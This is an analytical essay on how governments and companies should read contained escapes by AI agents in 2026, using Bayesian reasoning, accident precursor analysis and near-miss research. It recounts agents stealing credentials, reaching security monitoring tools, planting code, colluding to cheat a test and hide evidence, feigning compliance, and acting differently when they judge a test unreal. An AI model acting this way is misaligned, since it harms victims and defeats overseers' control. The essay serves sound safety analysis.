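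The record can also exaggerate the danger. When a company starts to search its logs properly, it finds more escapes even if its agents behave exactly as before. Someone who saw the disclosures increase in September and October might conclude that agents were misbehaving more, when part of the increase came from people looking harder. Companies' interests also affect what they disclose. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in an Associated Press report carried by WTOP that OpenAI has long described its models as dangerous, and that investors take this as a sign of how powerful they are. Google kept quiet about its own episodes for months. Company announcements are a sample that companies selected, and it is hard to tell in which direction the selection distorts it.

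### Luck counted as skill

The worked example counts every stopped escape as a success for the safeguards, whatever stopped it. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the attempt to plant malicious code during the UK AI Security Institute's July test failed because the software project's maintainer refused the code. This was partly skill, since maintainers routinely review strangers' code. But the Institute had not arranged for the maintainer to act as a barrier, and someone busier or more trusting might have accepted the code.

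The more likely luck was to stop an episode anyway, the weaker the evidence that the safeguards work. Let p be the chance that a planned safeguard stops an escape, and suppose an observer starts out considering every value of p equally likely, for an average estimate of 0.5. If luck plays no part, one stopped episode should raise the estimate to 0.67. If luck ends half of the episodes that the safeguard misses, the estimate should rise only to 0.56, and if luck ends nine out of ten, only to 0.51.

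This weakens Owen's reassurance in particular. If he counts only the escapes that planned safeguards would miss, and assumes that luck ends half of those, one stopped episode lowers his estimate from 1.0 to 0.81. It fell to 0.61 when he credited the safeguards alone.

### Accident precursor analysis

Engineers use accident precursor analysis to estimate how likely an accident was after an event that went part of the way towards one. The analyst lists every barrier between the event and the accident, and counts any that failed as having failed. A barrier that held may have done so by luck, so the analyst assigns it the failure rate it has in tests and past use. Combining these figures gives the probability that the event would have led to an accident.

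The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of this kind since 1979. Broadly, it treats an event as a precursor if the chance of damage to the reactor core was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the chance was at least one in a thousand.

A 1977 event at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio shows what the method is for. A relief valve stuck open, and operators misread the state of the cooling system and cut back the emergency water. After about twenty minutes they found the problem and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at 9% of full power and was not seriously damaged. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor had been at 97% power and they took more than two hours to isolate the valve. About half of the core melted. An analyst using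 the method would have asked how the Ohio event would have gone at full power with a slower crew, rather than counting it as a success because of its outcome.

The same reasoning applies to the imaginary grid episode, which ended because a neighbouring operator's engineer noticed odd voltages and telephoned. Isolation and the company's own monitoring both failed, so neither lowers the estimated risk. If there was a one in five chance that the engineer would have missed the voltages until too late, and a one in twenty chance that the shutdown would have failed once she called, the probability of a blackout was 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.24, or about one in four, even though nobody lost power. These numbers are invented, but such calculations can help a company decide where to spend money. In this example, a reliable alarm inside the company would have reduced the risk far more than a faster shutdown.

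AI developers would find the method harder to use than reactor engineers do. Reactor engineers get failure rates from decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for the monitoring of AI agents. Unlike a faulty valve, an agent may also try one barrier after another until it finds a weak one, so a barrier's failure rate against ordinary faults is a poor guide to how it will perform against a persistent agent.

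The barriers may also fail together. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand. If one in ten of each barrier's failures comes from a cause that knocks out all three, they will all fail together about one time in a hundred. Something like this happened at OpenAI in July. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* reports that when agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, they also obtained credentials for the security monitoring tool. Getting past one safeguard gave them a means of attacking another. A minister who reasons that no engineer relies on a single barrier is assuming that the barriers fail separately.

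A proper precursor analysis needs a full account of what happened, and outsiders rarely get one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in would address a specific set of questions, and that METR had said explicitly that it was not a comprehensive investigation of root causes. The first article from Eurasia Review proposes a common format for reporting near misses between AI agents and their limits. Each report would state the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and the effects. The US government took a step in that direction on 16 October, when the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as one in which a highly capable agent significantly breaches the limits on its task or on human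 oversight, without an operator or an attacker directing it to.

A common format would also discourage misuse of existing figures. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of the UK Institute's 122 runs, or 8%, but this is not an escape rate. According to Eurasia Review, it is not a failure rate for products that people can buy, because the testers had deliberately loosened the usual restrictions. λ also depends on how many agents are running, as well as on how each one behaves. If developers halved the chance of an escape per run and made four times as many runs, λ would double.

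Paul Christiano has made an informal comparison of this kind, asking how many steps separated July from a disaster. He led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the Hugging Face episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. By his account, it lacked two main escalations: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they did not aim to take over completely. A nuclear analyst would want to know the probability of each missing step, but nobody can supply one. Alarmed and reassured observers disagree mainly about how close the July agents were to those steps. Christiano thinks that building AI as fast as possible would carry something like an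 even chance of a takeover, which is far higher than most reassured observers would accept.

### Whether the next agent will be as easy to stop

So far q has been a fixed number that an observer gradually learns. If agents are changing, stopping one this year is evidence only about this year's q. A very small change would be enough to undo Owen's reassurance. He puts q at 0.67 after the stopped episode, and if it fell to 0.45 for the next generation of agents, his r would return to 1.0.

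The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The panel's central argument about the July episode is that stopping the agents does not demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable ones, because greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal what it is doing.

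That reason depends on a distinction between two causes of failure, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes from the brief. An AI system may fail because it lacks knowledge, misunderstands a request or makes a random mistake, and improving the system reduces these failures. It may also fail because its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what the user wants. Better planning makes this kind of failure worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more effectively. The panel puts the Hugging Face agents in the second category, since they worked together to cheat on a test and hide the evidence.

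The default interpretation in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. If that explained everything, λ would be high for reasons that competent engineers could fix, and q would not have to fall. The panel is more worried that today's training can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done. If so, it is an open question whether today's safeguards will work on agents that understand them and can plan around them.

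Experts outside the panel are divided in a similar way. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) place themselves between a cybersecurity community and an AI safety community. They describe the safety community as seeing mainly an alignment crisis that will get harder to solve as agents learn to reason covertly.

A reassured minister could object that the panel's claim is too easy to defend, because no single event could guarantee future control of AI or anything else. One lorry crossing a bridge safely does not prove that the bridge will hold a heavier one, and people still build bridges. This is a fair objection to the bare claim that stopping one episode gives no assurance. It is weaker against the panel's reason for that claim, because a bridge engineer knows how much heavier the next lorry is and can calculate the strain, while nobody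 has an equivalent calculation for the next AI agent. The panel does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

There is some evidence that q could fall. Christiano reports that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and he thinks that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. An agent can also appear to stop when it hasn't. Hindustan Times' *AI security needs to get much more robust* describes an OpenAI agent that had gone outside its permitted limits. When a researcher objected, it agreed in the chat to stay out of unauthorised databases, but then resumed its contact with the outside world. If the researcher had closed the window after reading the reply, the episode would have been recorded as a stopped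 escape.

### Detection comes before stopping

The chance of stopping an escape, q, is the chance that somebody notices it in time multiplied by the chance that they can then end it. After July, the companies worked mostly on preventing escapes. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, writes for the Institute for Security and Technology that laboratories moved quickly to lock things down after agents reached real systems. She argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. Stronger containment lowers λ, but it does not raise q if nobody is watching for agents that get out.

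The timings from 2026 support her view that most of the delay is in noticing the problem. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the UK Institute ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July. The tests had begun three days earlier. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin shutting down its agents on 19 July, which was slow, but the break-in at Hugging Face had begun eight days earlier. Eurasia Review proposes that people have control if they can prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions "within the time the mission requires", so a shutdown that works but comes a week late would be a failure.

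Verma's claim that detection is falling behind is about a trend, but these timings come from a single summer. The best support for her claim is the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in the same week as her article. It describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning. The Institute's pre-release testing indicates that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Losing the reasoning text would matter a great deal, because actions alone can be ambiguous. Because of that ambiguity, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue in June after an alert about scanning.

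### The reply that defences improve too

The usual answer is that AI also helps defenders. Thickstun told the Associated Press in July that people have dealt with cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the capabilities that let language models carry out attacks also let them analyse threats and build defences. If both sides improve at the same rate, q need not fall. It might rise, since defenders can choose what an agent can access and can monitor it continuously.

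Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published before the episodes of 2026, makes a broader version of the case. People have always delegated work to others who might pursue their own ends, and societies have developed many techniques for supervising them. The essay argues that many of these techniques will work on AI agents, and that some will work better on agents than on people. Its author still expects trial and error, as with any new technology.

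Events since July give this view some support. According to SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, OpenAI told lawmakers that it was developing automated shutdown. It also accepted delays to its research and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. A company with money can raise its own q quickly after an embarrassment. OpenAI also wasn't using the automatic reviewer it offers to customers in July, though that was a better defence than the one it had in place.

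The main weakness in the argument that defences improve is that the reviewer was switched off. Better tools raise q only where somebody runs them, and the pressure to leave them off is often strongest in tests of what a model can do without restrictions. Homeland Security Newswire's article on the "War Games" problem makes a similar complaint. It objects to the word "rogue" because computer scientists have known for decades that software with a fixed objective and no specified limits will try every route to that objective. If so, the remedies existed and the companies had not applied them. This counts against the idea that nobody can control agents, but also against relying on the companies to apply the remedies next time.

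Supervision also takes effort, and people tend to limit how much of it they do. The Understanding AI essay describes how its author, while testing a coding agent, often did not understand why it was asking for permission to run a command. He grew annoyed with approving the requests and began to give the agent blanket permission for many common commands. He sees this as a reason to find better methods of supervision. He may be right, but he was one careful person supervising one agent, and OpenAI's test involved about 1,200 agents.

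Trial and error also works only while people survive the errors and find out about them. Each 2026 episode eventually met both conditions. If an agent did irreversible damage before anyone noticed, defenders would get no second attempt, however fast they learned afterwards.

Some defences should hold up better than others as agents become more capable. SC Media's commentary recommends enforcing permissions outside the model, so that an agent without the credentials for a payment system cannot make a payment, whatever it decides. This barrier works without anyone having to read the agent's intentions, but it requires the software around the agent to have no flaws, which is hard to achieve. In July, agents got out through unknown flaws in one of the few servers they could reach. SC Media's contributors had also collected seven cases in which a restricted coding agent got past its limits through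 trusted software outside them. They conclude that the boundary must include every system that receives, trusts or acts on what the agent produces.

So the reply defeats the claim that q must fall. But we still can't infer from one stopped episode that the next will be stopped, because whether defenders keep up depends on decisions that companies have yet to make. Finding q for the next generation of agents will require measuring it on those agents.

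### Testing whether agents stop

In principle, an organisation can test directly whether its safeguards stop an agent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation orders an agent to stop and then checks that it can no longer access any system and is no longer doing anything. The agent's agreement to stop is not enough, because it may still have its tools. The organisation also has to run the drill on agents working as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what they can do together.

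Drills produce evidence far faster than accidents do. An observer who began like Ruth or Owen, with no idea of q, would estimate it at 0.67 after one successful stop and 0.95 after twenty. To be 95% sure that people can stop at least 99 of every 100 escapes, the same observer would need about 300 successful drills in a row, and would have to start again whenever the agents changed substantially.

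A drill measures how well people can stop an agent they already know about, so it doesn't test detection. An organisation could test detection by having some agents break a rule harmlessly and seeing how long its monitors take to notice. Agents may also behave differently in a drill. During Anthropic's tests in 2026, models reasoned about whether the systems they encountered were real, and some carried on because they decided the systems were not. An agent that can make that judgement might stop promptly in a drill but not in a real incident.

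Outside testers would need time and access to run such drills on the most advanced models. The New Indian Express says the UK Institute's testing period before a model's release has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site at OpenAI and had no access to the model.

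## Do people and organisations find near misses reassuring or alarming?

Ruth and Owen reached opposite conclusions by applying the same arithmetic to different starting beliefs. Real people seldom do this arithmetic. Since 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study risk at Georgetown University, have published experiments on what people conclude from near misses. People mostly relax, but less so when something about the event makes the harm easy to picture.

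*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) limits the term "near miss" to "chance-dependent good outcomes" and excludes crises that people avert by last-minute heroic efforts. A hurricane that weakens before it reaches a town is a near miss in this sense, but one that arrives at full strength is not if the town survives because crews spent the night reinforcing the sea wall. Several of the 2026 AI episodes look more like the second case, so the experimental findings don't directly apply to them.

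### The lucky manager

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to grade a project manager. In the story, which Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen later described in *Harvard Business Review*, the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project is short of time, so he skips a peer review and doesn't investigate a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft could keep sending data because of how it happened to be aligned with the sun. The rest read that the alignment was unlucky and the spacecraft was lost.

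Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager who lost his spacecraft, even though all three had made the same decisions. If anything, the lucky manager should have scored lower than the successful one, because the near miss proved that the flaw he had ignored was real. Participants knew this but gave it almost no weight. The NASA staff made the same mistake as the students, although judging missions was part of their jobs.

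In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to risk damaging its wheels. Everyone received the same data on how often wheels failed, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

These participants felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish felt risk from calculated risk. They suggest that people calculate risk by following rules, such as reading a table of failure rates, but feel it by association. For example, a person thinking of driving through a storm remembers that an earlier drive went fine and feels calm. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were rationally updating their beliefs, as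 Ruth and Owen do, and concluded that this did not explain the results well.

An official may sincerely say that a stopped episode reassured him even though his estimate of the danger has not changed.

### When the odds are already known

In the first study in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), participants decided whether to buy flood insurance. Those who had read about earlier near misses were less likely to buy it. This was true of both the general public and people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters, whom Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes as professional risk experts.

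In the second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. The researchers varied the stated probability of damage, but the near-miss information still had a strong effect. People appeared to treat good luck as a sign that they were resilient.

The researchers can call this a mistake because the probability was stated. Suppose each hurricane damages 30% of the houses it passes, purely at random. Of 1,000 houses, about 343 will come through three hurricanes untouched. Their owners may feel that their houses are sturdy, but the good record is no evidence of that, and a fourth hurricane will still damage about 103 of them, or 30%.

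Now suppose that half of the houses are sturdy, with a 10% chance of damage in each hurricane, and half are fragile, with a 50% chance. The average is still 30%, but nobody knows which kind of house they own. An owner whose house has come through three hurricanes without damage can conclude that it is probably sturdy and that its chance of damage in the next one is about 16%, so she is right to feel reassured. After only one hurricane without damage, the chance would have fallen to about 24%.

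Participants in the evacuation study knew the probability, and the near miss did not change it. Officials judging an AI episode could learn something about the risk from it, because nobody can tell them how often people fail to stop an escaped agent. The experiments therefore don't show that a reassured official is irrational, but they do suggest that he would probably have felt reassured even if the episode had taught him nothing.

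### Disasters that almost happened

Near misses can reassure or alarm people, depending on how they interpret them. Tinsley and colleagues found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) underestimate later danger and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) take more precautions. For example, telling a family that the last hurricane left their house untouched encourages the resilient interpretation, but adding that it dropped a tree on the car next door makes the vulnerable one more likely.

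The pattern appeared in household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling with a storm approaching. It also held among people with different levels of expertise in the hazard.

Resilient near misses correspond closely to the reassuring reading of a stopped AI episode, and vulnerable ones to the alarmed reading. The match is imperfect because the participants were judging their own exposure to a storm, not whether governments should sign anything. But the finding that the same facts can push people in either direction, depending on which part of the story they notice, is consistent with both ministers in the grid example reacting normally.

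In *Close encounters*, a summary for people who work on disaster risk, Dillon writes that every near miss has "some plasticity in interpretation" and can serve as evidence that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. In *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) examined how people arrive at one interpretation or the other, and again found that the interpretation shaped both their perception of risk and their later preparations.

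### Does alarm add caution or only restore it?

Advocates of a treaty want a frightening episode to make officials more cautious than they were before it. Tinsley and colleagues say that vulnerable near misses "encourage more mitigation", but this phrase alone doesn't establish that effect, because a vulnerable near miss could produce more caution than a resilient one yet no more than hearing of no near miss at all.

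The experiments mostly support this weaker effect. According to Dillon's summary, people who have heard about a vulnerable near miss are more likely to protect themselves than people who have heard about a resilient one. She describes the news of harm as counteracting the resilient effect. The clearest comparison with people who heard nothing comes from the first experiment in Dillon and Tinsley (2015), *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. Three groups faced a hurricane threat. One had no information about earlier near misses, one knew of a near miss without negative consequences, and one knew of a near miss in which the harm was salient. The group that knew of the harmless near miss was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others. The reported finding doesn't include greater caution in the group that knew of the harm than in the uninformed group.

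So a vulnerable near miss probably restores the caution that a resilient one removes, without adding to it. That is the safest conclusion for hazards like hurricanes, but there are two reasons to be careful about extending it. First, the lack of a reported difference between two groups doesn't show that they behave identically. Second, the uninformed participants already knew what a hurricane was and that one was threatening them, so news of an old storm could hardly have alerted them to a new kind of danger. Before July 2026, by contrast, many officials had probably never thought seriously about AI agents breaking into another company's servers. They learned from the first episode both that such things happen and that somebody stopped this one. Learning that they happen could well have raised officials' caution above its starting point.

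In the 2015 paper, Dillon and Tinsley also measured participants' appetite for risk and general optimism. Appetite for risk stayed the same whichever story people had read, but optimism changed and explained some of the near miss's effect on their decisions. People who read about an escape with no visible damage became more optimistic and then took less protective action.

The second experiment tested whether messages about the risk could offset the influence of a near miss. Dillon advises people who issue public warnings that facts about cost and probability may not be enough, because people with different near-miss experiences will judge the same facts differently. She recommends attention to the narrative that accompanies the numbers, and thinks that people who have had a resilient near miss may need extra information about possible harm. By this account, a briefing that said only "agents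 obtained administrator access, and the service kept running" would reassure some officials more than one that also described what an administrator could have deleted.

### Cyber attacks and failed bombs

A rogue AI episode has more in common with a cyber attack than with a hurricane, and the evidence on cyber attacks is more mixed. In the first of two experiments in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) varied whether people remembered a near miss and whether their choice was worded as a possible gain or a possible loss. When the choice was worded as a gain, remembering a near miss made people choose safer options than remembering none, contrary to the usual result for hurricanes.

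Their second experiment worded every outcome as a loss and gave each person a past experience of a false alarm, a near miss or a successful attack. People who had experienced a successful attack chose the safest responses, those who had experienced a false alarm chose the least safe, and those who had experienced a near miss fell in between. An official who labels an AI episode a false alarm should therefore end up less careful than one who labels it a near miss, even if both read the same log.

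Some terrorist attacks are near misses because a bomb fails to explode. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* (2014) combined a field study with two laboratory experiments. People's concern rose after a failed attack and then declined, as it does after a successful one. It declined partly because their sense of how close the attack had come to succeeding faded. An event that felt like a vulnerable near miss in the first week can feel like a resilient one by the sixth month, even though the facts are the same.

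Fear of terrorism in general declined more slowly than fear of the particular kind of attack, and further attempts revived it. People also judged the same event differently depending on what they knew about earlier attempts, and they struggled to assess an event when they had nothing to compare it with. If AI follows the same course, officials will forget about agents escaping from security tests before they stop worrying about AI, and a new episode every few weeks will hold their attention longer than one large episode would. The lack of comparisons may matter most at the start. In July hardly any official knew of an earlier break-in by AI agents to compare with the one at Hugging Face, so whoever supplied the first comparison had an unusual amount of influence.

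Fading alarm is also consistent with other work by the same group. In *The Perception of Terrorist Events to Improve Risk Communication*, Robin Dillon, under her fuller name Dillon-Merrill, writes that vulnerable near misses encourage protective action "at least initially". In *Individuals’ Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, part of a related project for a research centre at the University of Southern California, Dillon-Merrill, Tinsley and Shiffman found that participants largely discounted a near miss, including the part that luck had played in preventing casualties. They also found that people who heard only the news of an attack were more likely to put off attending a public event than people who also received a message designed to prepare them for such news. Officials trying to calm the public after a real attack would welcome that result, but it also means that reassurance works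 whether or not the listener has grounds for it.

### How solid the evidence is

Most of these experiments come from one research group. The effect has appeared with several hazards and several kinds of participants, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one questionnaire, but it would deserve more confidence if rival groups had tried to overturn it. The best-known work from outside the group, by Rosoff and colleagues, partly conflicts with its results.

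Participants also faced imaginary consequences, so real evacuations are a harder test. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran followed later that summer. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked whether people in South Carolina who had left home needlessly for Bertha stayed put for Fran. According to Dillon, they found no "cry wolf" effect, and the earlier evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions. A single storm season can't settle the matter, but it suggests that the laboratory effect is weaker when people can consult officials, neighbours and a real forecast.

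Reactions to near misses also depend on temperament. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures a person's general tendency to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. The researchers tested 21 questions on 298 people recruited online and kept the ten that worked best. Scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario, and the questionnaire measured something different from appetite for risk. Two ministers could therefore disagree about an episode because of temperament, and a more detailed briefing would not necessarily lead them to agree.

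### Airlines

Organisations might avoid the errors that individuals make, because they have safety departments, records and procedures. Commercial aviation is a good test of this because airlines have collected reports of near misses for decades. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied whether American airlines' safety improved after accidents and after near misses between 1990 and 2007. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes the study.

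Airlines learned from their own accidents, from other airlines' accidents, and from near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger, even though some of those events could have ended just as badly. The study attributes part of the problem to success. When things go well, decision-makers settle into routines and "reduce organizational search activities aimed at identifying further system improvements".

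This study is more relevant to governments than the laboratory experiments because it measures what organisations did over many years, in an industry where mistakes kill people. Like the hurricane participants, the airlines distinguished between danger they could see and danger they had to infer. Aviation also has international rules, mandatory investigations and a regulator that can ground aircraft. AI companies work without most of these, so they would presumably find it harder than airlines do to learn from an episode whose danger isn't obvious.

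### Nuclear commands

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used accidents and close calls involving American nuclear weapons to test two theories. One held that careful organisations can run dangerous technology almost without error if they put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. The other, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, held that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan came to think that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, because he found many more close calls than the official safety record suggested, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the first theory.

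One near miss resembles an AI sandbox failure. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack meant only for a test appeared as a real one on the screens of the American warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and concluded that, in an important sense, the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly judged the false information from the machines.

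This reading is almost entirely reassuring, and it was partly right. The officers did their job, and the military set up a separate facility so that tests would no longer run on the live system. Sagan worried about what organisations do with such conclusions over time. He found that commands had reasons to keep close calls quiet, to blame the person at the controls and to remember a lucky outcome as proof of good design. Secrecy then kept other units from learning that the same thing could happen to them.

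Some safeguards created new dangers. In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It was there to watch an early-warning radar station so that, if the station went silent, commanders could tell an attack from a technical fault. If the aircraft had hit the station instead of the sea ice, both would have gone silent at once, which would have looked like an attack. An inquiry limited to whether the bombs had stayed safe would have missed this danger.

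Sagan's work suggests that an organisation will see its own close calls as reassuring whenever it controls the evidence. Google's months of silence about its Gemini episodes fit that expectation. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face fits it less well, since the company published a long list of its own mistakes. But by then Hugging Face had announced the attack, and OpenAI had let outside investigators examine what happened.

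### The space shuttle

People who work near a hazard do not always need an outcome to reassure them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records behind the loss. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the accident, showed that engineers had known about damage to these seals since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981.

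The seal's design allowed for no damage. When the engineers found some, they studied it, calculated that the seal still had a safety margin and approved the next flight, which returned safely. When they found more damage later, they compared it with the earlier damage instead of the original design, and it looked acceptable. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal what they would once have treated as a warning. She found people who mostly followed the rules, not reckless managers who broke them, and each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it.

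The same thing happened with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. Pieces regularly broke off and hit the spacecraft, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters, and NASA kept flying while it looked into the cause. In January 2003 foam from the same part of the tank made a hole in Columbia's wing, and two weeks later the shuttle broke up on its return, again killing all seven people on board.

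Dillon and Tinsley's participants reacted to a single story that ended well, whereas the shuttle engineers Vaughan studied reacted to a series of near misses, during which their standard for acceptable risk shifted. If AI developers follow the same pattern, they will treat the first escapes as emergencies and later ones as routine. There are hints of this at OpenAI, where staff noticed warning signs in May and again in June and let the work continue both times.

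Hindsight makes that sequence look neater than it was. After a disaster, investigators look for the signals that people missed, but not for the thousands of similar signals that led nowhere. Vaughan stressed that the warnings about the O-rings had seemed mixed, weak or routine when they arrived. The pattern at OpenAI would be stronger evidence of normalisation if somebody showed that staff had reacted more sharply to similar alerts a year earlier.

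### Who gains from each reading

Politicians and companies have interests in how a near miss is interpreted, besides getting it right. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) draws on fifteen crises. It argues that after a disruptive event, office-holders and their critics compete to define how serious it was, who caused it and what should follow. It calls this a framing contest. The outcome affects who takes the blame and who gains support, as well as whether existing rules survive. The side that wins politically need not win on policy.

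Different groups benefit from reading a rogue AI episode as reassuring or alarming. The reassuring reading helps the company that ran the agents, and any minister who has said that new laws are unnecessary, since the alarmed reading would make him look careless. The alarmed reading helps opposition critics and campaigners who already have a draft treaty. A minister who took office last month can admit that the safeguards were poor more easily than one who has been in charge for years, because he can blame his predecessor. A minister can also express alarm more freely when the episode began abroad, because the failure was somebody else's.

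An organisation's interests are not always so simple. As a victim, Hugging Face had reason to stress both that the attack was serious and that its defenders had coped. An AI company might accept an alarming account of its own agents if the account makes them look powerful, as John Thickstun suggested of OpenAI.

A near miss is hard to present as reassuring when the people doing so can no longer control which facts come out, whether because of an independent inquiry, a victim publishing its own logs or another episode soon afterwards. All three happened in 2026. It is harder still when the person claiming that "the safeguards worked" did not stop the episode, because listeners can ask whose safeguards he means. If nobody outside the company knows what happened and nothing was damaged, the reassuring interpretation may go unchallenged.

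Dillon and Tinsley's experiments can help explain why an official feels reassured, and Boin and colleagues' theory of framing contests why an official might claim to be reassured without feeling it. A speech alone rarely shows which is the case. Still, if only framing contests mattered, officials' statements should follow their earlier positions on regulation, whatever the details of the episode. If the near-miss effect also matters, officials with the same earlier positions should respond differently to episodes with and without visible harm.

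### How far this applies to AI episodes

Chance saved the participants in the experiments, while people stopped several of the AI episodes. Tinsley and colleagues set aside cases where people intervened, but their basic finding, that people mistake luck for resilience, is still relevant. When a capable team shuts an agent down, it shows some real resilience, so reassurance should come at least as easily. But people may then credit the team with more than it did. OpenAI's shutdown on 19 July, for example, did nothing to stop the attack on Hugging Face.

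People who spend a night fighting an intrusion can also describe how close it came to succeeding, which can make the episode feel like a disaster that almost happened. There is usually no such account when harm is avoided by luck. In the Medicare episode, an agent opened files that happened to contain no patient records. This was a near miss in the strict sense used in the experiments, but there was no dramatic rescue to describe.

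The five episodes in which agents acted can be sorted by the cues that mattered in the experiments and the airline study, which were visible harm and obvious danger:

| Episode | What people could see | Interpretation to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, code and data | Vulnerable |
| Anthropic models | Malicious code on 15 systems | Vulnerable |
| Gemini test | No reported harm | Resilient |
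| Medicare portal | Opened files, no patient affected | Resilient |
| Epoch AI | Thousands of requests, no private data lost | Either |

These are guesses from studies of other hazards, and an official's temperament or interests could easily override them. An official body might also choose to stress the risk in a harmless episode, as Dillon advises people who issue warnings to do. The table's uncomfortable prediction is that governments would learn least from the quiet episodes, in which nobody intervened.

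The experiments don't show how groups interpret near misses. Ministers hear from security services, companies and advisers who may have interpreted the same event differently. Dillon identifies an open question about which interpretation prevails when some members of a group have had a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. A committee might correct one member's complacency, or everyone might defer to the calmest person in the room. Tinsley attributes organisations' failure to learn from near misses partly to dysfunctional leadership and partly to more basic psychology, so a change of leader would not necessarily fix it.

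The gap between felt and calculated risk is perhaps the most useful idea to apply to AI episodes, because an official can check for it in himself. Before and after reading the report of an episode, he could write down how likely he thinks it is that people would fail to stop the next escape. If his estimate falls, he can say which fact lowered it, and others can dispute that fact. If he feels calmer but his estimate is the same, he is in the position of the participants who drove the rover into the storm.

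## Did contained accidents in other fields lead to international agreements?

Contained accidents have sometimes led to international agreements, although a treaty requires several governments to worry about the same thing at about the same time. Governments made binding agreements after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the 2003 outbreak of the lung disease SARS, both of which were contained before the worst happened. They made none after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, nuclear accidents that released large amounts of radiation before responders could contain them, help to show whether a worse outcome at Three Mile Island would have led to an agreement.

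### Three Mile Island

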